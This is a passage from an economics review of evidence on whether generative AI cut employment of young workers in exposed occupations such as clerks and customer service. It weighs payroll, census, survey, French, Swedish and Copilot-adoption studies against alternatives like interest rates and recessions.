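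Neither type is quite the same as an AI agent in a firm's claims system. The main results use the March 2025 release of the index, which covered only Claude's consumer application. Later releases also cover the interface that other software uses to call the model, which is closer to how a firm would run an agent.

### Where the 19 percent comes from

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25 year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. If both groups start at 100, they end at 89 and 110, and

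1 − 89/110 = 0.19

Using the 110 as the counterfactual assumes that exposed occupations would have grown as fast as the others without AI, an assumption that cannot be confirmed from these figures. About half of the gap is growth that exposed occupations missed, and the other half is a fall in their employment. The two groups also affect each other. If a graduate who can't find work as a claims clerk becomes a nursing assistant instead, the 89 goes down and the 110 goes up, which widens the gap from both sides.

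The two most exposed fifths of occupations held 57 percent of this age group's jobs in 2022, so their decline reduced the group's employment by about 6 percent. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, leaving the group's employment down 1.9 percent. Employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11 percent. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample, and the paper finds no evidence of widespread job displacement.

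Earlier versions of the paper reported a gap of 13 percent, using data to July 2025, and then 16 percent, using data to September 2025. Both figures came from a regression that compares exposed and unexposed young workers inside the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's jobs equally. The 19 percent figure is a simple ratio without that adjustment. By the same ratio, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown from 15 to 19 percent, not from 13.

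The authors say they now prefer the simple ratio because it requires no modelling choices. But the within-firm result also weakened after they improved the matching of ADP's jobs to occupation codes and filled in missing codes. The August 2025 method originally gave a gap of 11.7 log points for the most exposed fifth (at this size, log points are close to percentages). On the current data it gives 5.3, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 12.8 for the next most exposed fifth, about the same as before. A version that includes more small firms gives 6.8 and 11.3 for these two groups, both statistically significant.

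This matters for clerks because most clerical occupations are in the most exposed fifth, where the within-firm evidence is weakest. The next fifth consists largely of managers and supervisors. Part of the 19 percent probably arises because firms with many exposed young workers grew more slowly than others, for whatever reason. But the within-firm comparison can hide real effects of AI. For example, an insurer that employs almost only clerks and stops all hiring has few unexposed young workers to compare with its young clerks.

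The missing codes also affect the size of the decline. ADP has no job title for roughly 30 percent of the workers, and the authors fill the gap, where they can, with the same person's earlier or later code. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth is 12 percent below its November 2022 level with this step and 8 percent below without it.

### Hires and separations

A worker counts as a hire when they appear on the payroll of a firm where they were absent the month before, and as a separation when they disappear from it. The hiring rate is the number of hires over twelve months divided by the group's headcount a year earlier, and the separation rate is calculated the same way.

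Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen at all ages, in exposed and unexposed occupations. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed. If employers had been pushing young people out of exposed jobs, separations there should have risen, or at least fallen less. The gap came from the hiring rate, which fell further for exposed young workers than for unexposed ones. Neither the number of people turning 26 nor the number switching occupations changed enough to matter.

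Workers age out of the 22 to 25 band, which is another reason to read the headcount figures as mostly about hiring. The band spans 48 months, and June 2026 came 43 months after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. About nine in ten of the people in the band at that time had since turned 26, so its size now depends mainly on recent recruitment and on whether recruits stay.

However, the payroll records show that a worker left but not whether they quit or were laid off. The separation rate can fall while layoffs rise if quits fall by more, and the national quit rate did drop over these years. The paper cites suggestive evidence from California of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Its own figures on hires and separations also cover only firms with continuous records since January 2018, which leaves out every firm that failed. The paper therefore finds that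 separations did not cause the gap at surviving firms, but this does not show that AI caused no layoffs.

Some of the fall in hiring follows from the fall in departures, because firms have fewer posts to backfill when fewer people leave. Headcount in exposed jobs shrank, so hiring must have fallen by more than departures did. But a count of hires does not distinguish a hire the firm avoided from one it would not have wanted anyway.

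Pay has moved much less than employment. Changes in base salary differ little by age or exposure, and starting pay for young recruits has no clear relation to exposure. If employers wanted fewer young clerks, they would probably offer them less, though wages often take years to adjust. Base salary also excludes bonuses, overtime and commission.

### Customer service and other clerical work

Customer service is the clerical occupation that the authors examine most closely. In the 2025 version, employment of the youngest customer service representatives fell considerably after 2022, while it kept growing for other age groups. The authors chart this decline but don't give a percentage. They report that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak to September 2025. They describe a similar pattern for a wider group of clerks who deal with the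 public. The 2026 version again lists customer support among the occupations with substantial declines for early-career workers.

Another comparison was limited to occupations that people cannot do from home, to test whether remote work explains the gap. The more exposed jobs in this group include tellers, office and file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations here too, so a move to remote work or offshore staff is unlikely to fully explain the gap for clerical jobs.

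The results by type of AI use point the same way. This analysis related each occupation's employment change to its automating, complementary and overall use of Claude at the same time. An occupation one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher in automating use had about 10 percent lower employment growth among 22 to 25 year-olds. The figure was about 4 percent for ages 26 to 30 and under 1 percent for people over 50. Complementary use had no significant association with growth for young workers, and was associated with 2.4 percent higher growth for workers aged 41 to 49. Receptionists and accountants are among the occupations with the most automating use, as are customer service representatives in the later releases.

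The authors call this their most direct evidence on how AI might be reducing young employment. It is better evidence than exposure alone, because there is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates would particularly affect jobs that people delegate to Claude. With the later releases of the index, the automation figure for the youngest group is 8.4 percent, so the result does not depend on a single release. But the index records what Claude's users choose to do, and those users may not work for the firms in ADP's sample. Jobs made up of self-contained tasks are also easier to send abroad or cut in a downturn, as well as easier to delegate to a model.

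ADP's firm identifiers are anonymous, so the authors could not link a firm's hiring to its adoption of AI, which studies in a later section do. They instead grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states with heavy Claude use may also have large technology industries, which were cutting back for other reasons.

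### What the controls do to the gap

To test other explanations, the authors compare only the most and least exposed fifths, which gives a slightly different figure from the 19 percent. The table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth was for 22 to 25 year-olds in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. Standard errors are in brackets. If an estimate is less than about twice its standard error, the true difference could plausibly be zero.

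| Occupational differences the authors control for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 (3.6) | 19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 (4.1) | 17.4 (3.8) |
| Work from home | 15.2 (4.6) | 18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 (5.3) | 5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | 8.0 (5.7) | 5.1 (7.5) |

Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimated gap, and leaving out technology firms lowers it from 19.3 to 16.6 points, so overhiring at software companies cannot explain much of it. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates has a larger effect, halving the gap in the paper's preferred sample and cutting it by more than two thirds in the other sample.

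One possible explanation is that something happened to graduates in general. The pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties, and employers may have become warier of them. Exposed jobs would then suffer even without AI, because they are graduate jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that AI may take effect through education. They argue that language models are better at replacing codified knowledge, the kind textbooks teach, than what people learn through experience. If so, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. They treat the estimates of 9 points with the control and 18 points without it as a range.

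The reply is reasonable, but this comparison cannot test it. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so few pairs of occupations have similar education but different exposure. Employment of young workers also grew more slowly in occupations that scored high for codified knowledge, but this relation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates. The range also understates the uncertainty in the data. With all three controls, the 95 percent interval around the 8.0-point shortfall runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to an advantage of about 3.

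For clerical work, it is simpler and more useful to split occupations by the share of workers with degrees. In occupations where over 70 percent have degrees, employment fell, and exposure made little difference. In occupations where under 30 percent do, employment grew in the least exposed and fell in the most exposed, and the difference was visible among workers up to the age of 30. Many clerical jobs do not require a degree, so weaker graduates do not explain why employment of young people in those jobs fell relative to that of young warehouse workers and cleaners.

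### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The gap also started to form too early for language models to explain all of it. The November 2025 version of the paper reported that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before the models came into wide use, but the 2026 version, with data back to 2018, reports that it did.

Exposed occupations did well in the pandemic, when office staff, unlike waiters, could work from home. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, then fell by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall, up to about November 2022, reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level. The authors argue that if the fall were only a return to normal, it should have stopped in late 2022.

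That answers the simplest version of the objection, but it does not show that anything changed when ChatGPT arrived. The relative decline averaged about 5.5 points a year from mid-2020 to November 2022, and a little under 5 points a year from then to June 2026. The release date cannot be identified from the speed of the decline alone. One cause may have faded as another took over, which would be a coincidence but not an absurd one, since a rebound from a shock has to end. Or some slower change may have been at work throughout. The authors concede that these patterns cannot be read as causal effects of AI, and name pandemic schooling and remote work as other possible causes.

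### Interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, offers the most developed alternative explanation. It analysed 238 million American job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The economists argue that hiring slowed first, and headcount then fell because employers did not replace people who left.

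They add that about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They say these industries are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. They also doubt that firms could have reorganised so quickly. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for companies.

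The Stanford economists replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Using other researchers' estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates, they found that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI. In the August 2026 paper, controlling for this sensitivity narrows the gap only from 17.9 to 17.8 points.

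This evidence is weaker than it looks. The sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, as the authors acknowledge. They do not distinguish young workers from old. They could easily miss how expensive capital squeezed software firms and banks in 2022, which is the effect Iscenko and Curto Millet have in mind.

The better reply is that the simple gap kept growing after interest rates stabilised and then fell, widening from 15 to 19 percent over the last year of data. A shock in 2022 does not easily explain this, unless employers stayed cautious for other reasons. But the same note reports that, with firm-level controls, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and it suggests that other factors explain at least part of the earlier decline. Interest rates may well account for much of the fall up to 2023, including the months that made the original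 chart so striking.

### Junior and senior postings

Iscenko and Curto Millet also question whether the harm is specific to young people. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where the employer hires nobody and lays nobody off for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them, so the 22 to 25 band shrinks by a quarter. Every older band stays the same size, because people move in from below as others move out. A hiring freeze that treats all ages alike therefore looks as if it specifically harms young workers.

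Their postings data are consistent with this. Within exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior jobs have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and junior postings stabilised sooner. Wang and colleagues, using data from the same provider, find that senior postings adjusted to AI earlier than junior ones.

This undermines one of the main arguments in the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use experienced workers as a check, reasoning that anything else distinctive about exposed occupations should affect older staff too, and the employment of older staff did not diverge. But a hiring freeze hardly changes the number of older staff within a few years, so its stability is weak evidence about the cause. They respond that, in their counts of hires, firms cut recruitment of exposed young workers below the rate needed to maintain their numbers, but did not do so for other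 groups. They also found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree. On the postings data, they warn that AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling, a problem that payroll records avoid.

The count of hires is stronger evidence because it measures recruitment directly. But postings for junior and senior workers fell in parallel, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that AI replaces only what juniors know. It fits better with the idea that AI reduces the need for new clerks of any age. An employer who needed fewer new clerks would advertise fewer jobs at every level, and the shortfall would appear first among the youngest workers.

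Fortune (2026) reports a broader form of the objection from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who attributes entry-level workers' troubles to the low-hire, low-fire market. Hires and separations both fell in ADP's data, which supports his description of the market. But a general slowdown explains only why young workers did badly, not why young clerks did worse than young cleaners. Exposed occupations must have cooled more for some further reason, and the possible reasons are those above, including AI.

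### How far the sample represents the country

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their figures with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey's gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Census Bureau changed its population weights for 2024, and counting respondents without weights raises the survey's gap to 4.7 points, still about a third of ADP's.

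The two sources give similar results in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the survey. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young employment growing faster in exposed jobs, such as hospital billing, than in unexposed ones, and ADP shows the opposite. The authors warn against extrapolating the size of the gap to the whole economy, partly because young people whom ADP's mostly large clients did not hire may have found similar work at firms outside the sample. A study of government administrative records, which cover far more employers, finds a gap in the same direction.

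## Government records and the definition of a hire

Two sets of US government data cover the small, new and failing employers that ADP's sample mostly leaves out. Both show worsening employment for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, though the evidence in one is much weaker. Whether the data show fewer hires or more departures depends on which official definition of a hire the researcher uses.

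### Employer records and household interviews

The Census Bureau compiles the Quarterly Workforce Indicators from administrative records that match workers to their employers. The indicators cover employment, hires, separations and the pay of new hires for each state and detailed private industry, by age band. They don't include occupations, so an insurer's claims clerks and security guards fall into the same count, and researchers have to score the whole industry by its usual mix of jobs. The records also don't show why workers left.

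The Current Population Survey is a monthly household survey that records people's occupations, though its samples of young customer service representatives are small, as the previous section noted. Because the same people answer in successive months, researchers can also work out whether someone new to a job came from unemployment, from outside the labour force or from another job. The survey contains nothing about employers' decisions, and people who were never hired can't report which job they would have had.

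### Two estimates of the gap

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Meng and Chen put both sources through the same comparison:

R = (log young exposed − log young other) − (log older exposed − log older other)

Each term is the logarithm of a group's employment. "Exposed" means the top fifth of industries or occupations by the GPT-4 ratings that the payroll study also used. If R falls, young workers lost more ground in exposed jobs than older workers did. Subtracting the older group is meant to remove anything that affected exposed jobs at every age, such as insurers losing customers.

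In the employer records, young means 22 to 24 and older means 35 to 44. Meng and Chen compared the last quarter of 2025 with the year to September 2022, in the 21 states whose records go back far enough for a historical check. In the household survey, young means 22 to 25 and older means 30 to 49, and the comparison is between January–October 2022 and July 2025–September 2026. Standard errors are in brackets.

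| Change in log employment | Employer records | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed jobs | −0.143 | 0.002 |
| Young, other jobs | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Older, exposed jobs | 0.023 | 0.086 |
| Older, other jobs | 0.069 | 0.036 |
| Change in R | −0.178 (0.046) | −0.127 (0.056) |

A change of −0.178 is a relative fall of about 16 percent, and −0.127 is about 12 percent. The two falls are similar in size but reflect different events. In the employer records, the number of young people in exposed industries fell by 13 percent, while in the household survey the number in exposed occupations did not change. The relative fall in the survey is growth that young people missed, because their employment rose in other occupations and older people's employment rose in the exposed ones.

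The survey's gap is also recent, since it was only −0.018 from November 2022 to June 2025 and opened after that. Meng and Chen calculate that the survey would not reliably have detected a gap smaller than about 11 percent in the earlier period, so it could have missed a real one. When they replaced the GPT-4 ratings with each of two other exposure scores, the later gap shrank to −0.076 and −0.073, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

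They then gave equal weight to each occupation in each state and month. The figures in the table add up everyone in a group before taking logarithms, so large occupations dominate. Suppose the exposed group had only customer service, where employment of young workers falls from 1,000 to 800, and actuarial work, where it rises from 10 to 11. Their combined employment falls by about 20 percent, but the average fall is about 6 percent if both occupations count equally.

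With equal weights, the survey estimate changed from −0.127 to −0.020 (0.020), so the true value could easily be zero. The estimate from employer records barely changed, from −0.156 to −0.162 on the national figures.

One possible reason is that the survey's gap is real but concentrated in a few very large occupations. That would fit an explanation centered on clerks, since customer service and general office work employ so many people. Another is sampling noise in those large occupations. The equal-weight version also has a flaw. Zero has no logarithm, so an occupation drops out of the calculation in any state and month where interviewers found no young person doing it. The survey therefore adds little to what the employer records show.

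### A recruit who leaves within the quarter

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators count hires in two ways. One count includes everyone who started a job with an employer during the quarter, and the other includes only those still employed there when it ended. The first is paired with a count of everyone who left during the quarter, and the second with a count of only those who left and had been employed there when it began. In both pairs, hires minus separations equals the change in employment over the quarter.

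Suppose a claims office recruits 60 clerks a quarter both before and after it installs an AI agent, and the only change is how many of the new clerks are gone within weeks.

| Invented claims office, one quarter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks who start | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, leave before the quarter ends | 10 | 25 |
| Existing clerks who leave | 50 | 50 |
| **All hires** | 60 | 60 |
| **All separations** | 60 | 75 |
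| **Hires still there at quarter's end** | 50 | 35 |
| **Separations of clerks there at its start** | 50 | 50 |
| Net change in headcount | 0 | −15 |

The office ends the second quarter 15 clerks short. A count of all hires shows no change in hiring and 15 more separations, while a count of only the hires still there at the end of the quarter shows 15 fewer hires and no change in separations. Both accounts are correct, so a newspaper could fairly report either a fall in hiring or a rise in separations.

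Meng and Chen found the same reversal in the real records. They split the relative fall in young employment in exposed industries into a part due to hiring and a part due to separations:

| Contribution to the relative fall, 2023–2025 | Hiring | Separations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hires and all separations | −0.046 (0.082) | −0.191 (0.086) | −0.237 |
| Only hires there at quarter's end, and separations of those there at its start | −0.148 (0.041) | −0.089 (0.033) | −0.237 |

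The total is larger than the −0.178 above because workers also move between age bands on their birthdays and because the published series do not match perfectly. Separations account for about four-fifths of the fall on the all-hires count, while hiring accounts for a little over three-fifths on the quarter-end count. These figures are relative to the comparison groups, so a negative entry under separations does not necessarily mean that more young people left than before. Their departures may have fallen, but by less than those of the comparison groups.

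The difference between the two hiring figures is 0.102 with a standard error of 0.058, so it may be partly chance. It also doesn't show that jobs got shorter, because the quarter-end count depends partly on when jobs start. A clerk who works for ten weeks from December to February is counted because the job spans the end of December, but a clerk who works for ten weeks from January to mid-March is not.

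The quarter-end count is the more useful of the two for separating reduced hiring from layoffs, because a recruit who lasts three weeks has hardly filled a post. But it can make layoffs look like reduced hiring. If an employer hires trainees as usual, finds that an AI agent can do the work without them, and lets them go during probation before the quarter ends, the count leaves them out. The ADP study falls between the two counts because it compares payrolls month by month, so it includes a recruit who stays into a second month but leaves before the quarter ends.

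### Fewer hires at a normal rate

In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used the same employer records to follow 22- to 24-year-olds in each industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of industries, their employment fell by a regression-adjusted 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. Tucker attributes most of the decline to fewer hires. He found the same association in most sectors of the economy, although a handful of sectors make up most of that fifth.

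He also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. Both findings can be true because the hiring rate is hires divided by headcount. An office with 100 young clerks that hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40 percent. If it shrinks to 70 young clerks and hires 28 a year, its rate is still 40 percent, but it hires 12 fewer people.

Meng and Chen recalculated Tucker's measures and found that by early 2025, the number of young hires still employed at quarter's end had fallen by about 18 percent in exposed industries relative to others, and separations from continuing jobs by about 15 percent. Measured as rates, the declines were 6 percent and 1 percent. An analyst who looked only at the rates would conclude that the labour market for young people had mostly recovered, when it had stabilised at a smaller size.

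Tucker's most direct evidence on unfilled posts concerns backfills, the hires that replace leavers. When ChatGPT appeared, both backfills and the jobs added by growing employers dropped abruptly for young workers compared with older workers in the same industries. Not replacing leavers is how the invented office would reduce its staff.

The drop is hard to attribute to automation, though, because it happened so quickly. ChatGPT was a consumer website in the last weeks of 2022. Hardly any insurer could have handed claims to it by January, and agents that could work through a claim alone came much later. Managers may have held back on hiring because they expected better tools soon, or something else may have happened at about the same time. Tucker's comparisons with older workers also show some signs that employment, hiring and separations began to shift around the start of the pandemic, and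 he suggests remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons.

### The same gap after 2001 and 2008

Meng and Chen applied their ranking of industries, based on 2022 staffing and GPT-4 ratings, to two periods when language models could not have replaced anyone. They measured the change in R from 2000 to early 2004, across the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and from 2007 to early 2011.

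| Period | Change in R | Young, exposed | Older, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −0.168 (0.047) | −0.108 | −0.068 |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | −0.193 (0.037) | −0.259 | −0.077 |
| 2022 to end of 2025 | −0.178 (0.046) | −0.143 | 0.023 |

The industries now ranked as exposed to AI lost young workers, relative to older ones, to almost the same extent after both earlier recessions. More young workers also started and left jobs in these industries within a quarter then than now.

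The fact that young workers have lost ground to older ones in exposed jobs is not enough to show that AI is the cause, because the same thing happened to about the same degree twice before without AI. Recessions probably cause it through hiring freezes, which shrink the youngest age group first. In both earlier periods, though, employment of older workers in exposed industries also fell by about 7 percent, and it has not fallen since 2022.

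Total employment also kept growing after 2022, unlike in the two recessions. Meng and Chen looked at 30 overlapping three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession, and in nearly all of them R changed by between −0.084 and 0.083. The recent change of −0.178 is far outside that range. Employers in exposed industries treated young applicants as they would in a slump, even though there was no national slump.

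AI could be the missing explanation, but so could a slump confined to certain sectors. To test the second explanation, Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the "exposed" label among industries 999 times. When any industry could receive the label, the draws almost never produced a gap as large as the real one (p = 0.002). When the label could move only between industries in the same broad sector, about 12 percent of the draws did. If AI were responsible, one would expect exposed industries to do worse than others in their sector, and it is not clear that they did. Tucker's finding that the pattern holds across most sectors is evidence against a sector-specific slump, but he used a different method, and the within-sector test relies on less variation.

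Interest rates remain the most obvious alternative explanation to AI. Tucker estimates that monetary policy shocks up to 2023 may account for as much as a quarter of young workers' relative decline to mid-2025, but he found no sign that they can explain how quickly hiring fell. Meng and Chen tried to test the same explanation but could not, because their ranking of rate-sensitive industries did not reliably predict which ones shrank when rates rose. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes most of the recent deterioration for young workers in general to the business cycle. It also attributes a meaningful share to growing demand for people with AI skills, which it argues raises the bar for entry-level jobs, a different mechanism from agents doing the work.

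Meng and Chen specified the historical comparison and the random-label test after seeing their main results, and they call both exploratory. They conclude that the records are consistent with the youngest workers having weaker access to exposed jobs, but they say they cannot attribute this to AI.

### How young people get into exposed jobs

The household survey is better suited to the narrower question of how often young people start jobs in exposed occupations. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic scored occupations on a combination of language models' capabilities and people's use of Claude at work, giving automated use twice the weight of assistance. Customer service representatives ranked second, and data entry keyers were also in the top ten, with 67 percent of their work covered.

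They then counted how many 22- to 25-year-olds reported a job each month that they had not had the month before. In occupations with no recorded exposure, the rate stayed at about 2 percent a month. In the most exposed quarter it dropped by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, entry into exposed jobs was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. They found no such fall for people over 25.

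Unemployment among people from exposed occupations barely moved relative to people from unexposed ones. This is evidence against large waves of layoffs, since by the study's own estimate a difference of about one percentage point would have been noticeable. It is much less informative about avoided hires. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation in the survey, and may not even count as unemployed if she stops looking or stays in education, so young people who are never hired tend to be missing from the occupational figures.

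In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed analysis, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also found that young people's lower employment in exposed occupations came mainly from fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, rather than from layoffs.

Meng and Chen's own attempt to measure entry shows how weak this evidence is. They linked respondents from month to month and compared young people with 30 to 49-year-olds. Since 2022, entry into exposed occupations by young people without jobs had changed by 1 percent, with a margin of error from a 28 percent fall to a 31 percent rise. That range includes both Massenkoff and McCrory's 14 percent estimate and no change at all. Moves from exposed jobs into unemployment had not risen noticeably.

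### Permanent contracts in France

French records distinguish between contract types, unlike American ones. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris, tracked the start and end of permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. It covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). A language model rated what AI could do in each occupation, taking into account expertise, physical presence and contact with people. Word-processing operators, translators and journalists were rated among the most exposed.

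Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) reports that among people aged 21 to 29, permanent hires fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. Endings of permanent contracts also fell, by 23 percent and 6 percent respectively.

The headline figure was about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. This is not a count of lost jobs, because most of the fall in hiring was offset by fewer people leaving. If the exposed occupations had begun with 100 hires and 100 departures, they would now have 72 hires and 77 departures, a net loss of five jobs rather than 28. The less exposed occupations, starting from the same point, would lose one or two.

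Cause and effect are hard to separate here. Part of the fall in permanent hiring may come from the loop in the earlier calculation, in which every office freezes hiring at once. AI could have started that loop or arrived when it was already under way. Permanent hiring would also fall if employers gave young clerks fixed-term contracts where they once gave permanent ones.

The French team had survey data that the American sources lack, from a Banque de France survey that asked firms how they use AI. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive use and other firms. So the French evidence points to slower turnover, with no measurable loss of staff at the heaviest users.

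Another French study, *Generative AI and the Changing Demand for Skills* (Maurin, 2026), used administrative data on job postings, applications and hires to compare occupations that had often required IT skills before ChatGPT with occupations that had not. Postings and hires fell for IT specialists and office jobs, mainly after professional AI tools spread in late 2023. This timing fits automation better than an immediate drop in 2022 would have. The remaining postings were less likely to require IT skills and attracted more applicants each, who tended to be younger and less educated. Posted wages did not rise. Maurin interprets these results to mean that AI lowered the skills these jobs require and that, because wages were rigid, the adjustment took the form of longer queues of applicants.

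### Swedish seniority rules

*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses the fullest data of any of these studies, monthly declarations by Swedish employers that cover everyone in work and include occupation and age. Like the within-firm version of the ADP study, it compares more and less exposed occupations inside the same employer in the same month. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations was 5.5 percent lower than in less exposed ones. The shortfall was 4.9 percent for ages 26 to 30, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3 percent.

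The average effect over the whole period since ChatGPT's release was much smaller, at 1 percent, because the decline did not really begin until 2024. The groups had already been drifting apart before ChatGPT by about as much as that average. For the youngest workers the earlier drift was upwards, so it cannot explain the later fall. The Swedish ranking also differs from the American one. Its ten most exposed occupations include writers, statisticians and software developers, but no clerks.

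In Sweden, the decline in job advertisements appears less closely tied to AI. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Across 4.6 million advertisements, postings for occupations highly exposed to AI began to fall further than others after the rate rise (−0.127 in logs), and a further drop after ChatGPT (−0.062) was not statistically significant. When exposure is measured with the GPT-4 scores that the American studies use, more of the decline falls in the ChatGPT period. Among occupations that people cannot do from home, exposed ones did lose about a fifth of their postings after ChatGPT. In the American payroll study, exposed occupations that cannot be done from home included bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, though the Swedish classification may not match exactly.

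The 5.5 percent figure measures employment, despite the word "hiring" in the paper's subtitle, and a smaller number of young staff could result from either reduced hiring or layoffs. Swedish employment-protection law gives employers who cut staff an incentive to lay off the most recent hires first. Lodefalk and colleagues give this as a possible explanation for part of the age pattern.

There is weak evidence of a similar pattern in the United States. Meng and Chen found a larger gap in the industries and states where union membership was above the median (−0.227) than where it was below (−0.163). Protecting existing workers would produce this difference, whether through seniority rules for layoffs or through hiring freezes, which unions prefer to layoffs. However, Meng and Chen looked for the difference only after seeing their main results, and median membership was under 5 percent, so a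 group could count as highly unionized with few union members. The gap did not depend on whether a state had a right-to-work law, which weakens unions.

The Swedish pattern also did not appear in Finland. Lodefalk and colleagues report that researchers who applied the same within-employer design there found no effect on young workers.

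## Studies of firms that adopted AI

An insurer that processes claims with an AI agent and one that bans the software get the same exposure score. To find out whether firms that use AI hire fewer people, researchers need to know which firms adopted it and when. They also need to account for the fact that firms choose when to adopt it. If growing firms adopt first, a simple comparison mixes the effect of AI with the effect of growth.

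Raymond and Dillon, economists at MIT and Microsoft Research, have handled this problem best so far. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, using a schedule of contract meetings that its customers had agreed to before the product went on sale.

### The contract reviews

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs a platform where companies store code, review changes and control who can edit what. GitHub Copilot works inside the programmer's editor and, in the period studied, mostly suggested the next lines of code and answered questions in a chat window. GitHub began selling it to businesses in January 2023.

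A programmer at a large company can't install a tool like GitHub Copilot without approval from lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff, and getting them together for a single product takes time. But firms that already use GitHub review their contract with its sales staff about once a year, and these people are already involved then. Even before Copilot, the share of firms adding ordinary GitHub licences rose from about 10 percent to 40 percent in the two months around a review.

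Raymond and Dillon took the date of each firm's first review after the launch from GitHub's schedule as it stood in December 2022. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot ten months before a firm with a review in December. The review date usually depended on the month in which the firm had signed its original contract, years earlier.

The sample has 5,414 private firms with headquarters in the Americas or Europe. On average they have 8,284 employees and are 47 years old, and together they employ about 38 percent of American programmers. Revelio Labs, which assembles job histories from public profiles (mostly on LinkedIn), supplied monthly counts of the firms' staff, hires and separations.

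The economists use a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compare the change in hiring at firms that have had their review with the change at firms still waiting for theirs. A firm moves from the second group to the first when its review arrives, whether or not it then buys Copilot, so its enthusiasm for AI does not determine its group.

The reviews affected purchases. Before its review, a firm without Copilot had about a 4 percent chance of buying it each month, and the chance jumped in the month of the review. A year after their reviews, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

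### From 7.6 percent to 29 percent

Twelve months after a review, firms were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers than firms still waiting for one. "Technical" here covers software engineers, testers, and people who run and secure computer systems.

The 7.6 percent is an average over all the reviewed firms, and the review made no difference to most of them. Some would have bought Copilot anyway, and others still had not bought it a year later. Suppose 100 firms have had their review and 100 similar firms have not. After a year, about 21 more firms in the first group have Copilot. If a review affects hiring only by prompting firms to buy Copilot, those 21 firms must account for the whole difference in hiring between the groups. Their own drop must then be almost five times the average. In logarithms,

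effect of adopting = effect of a review ÷ extra share of firms that adopt = −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.34

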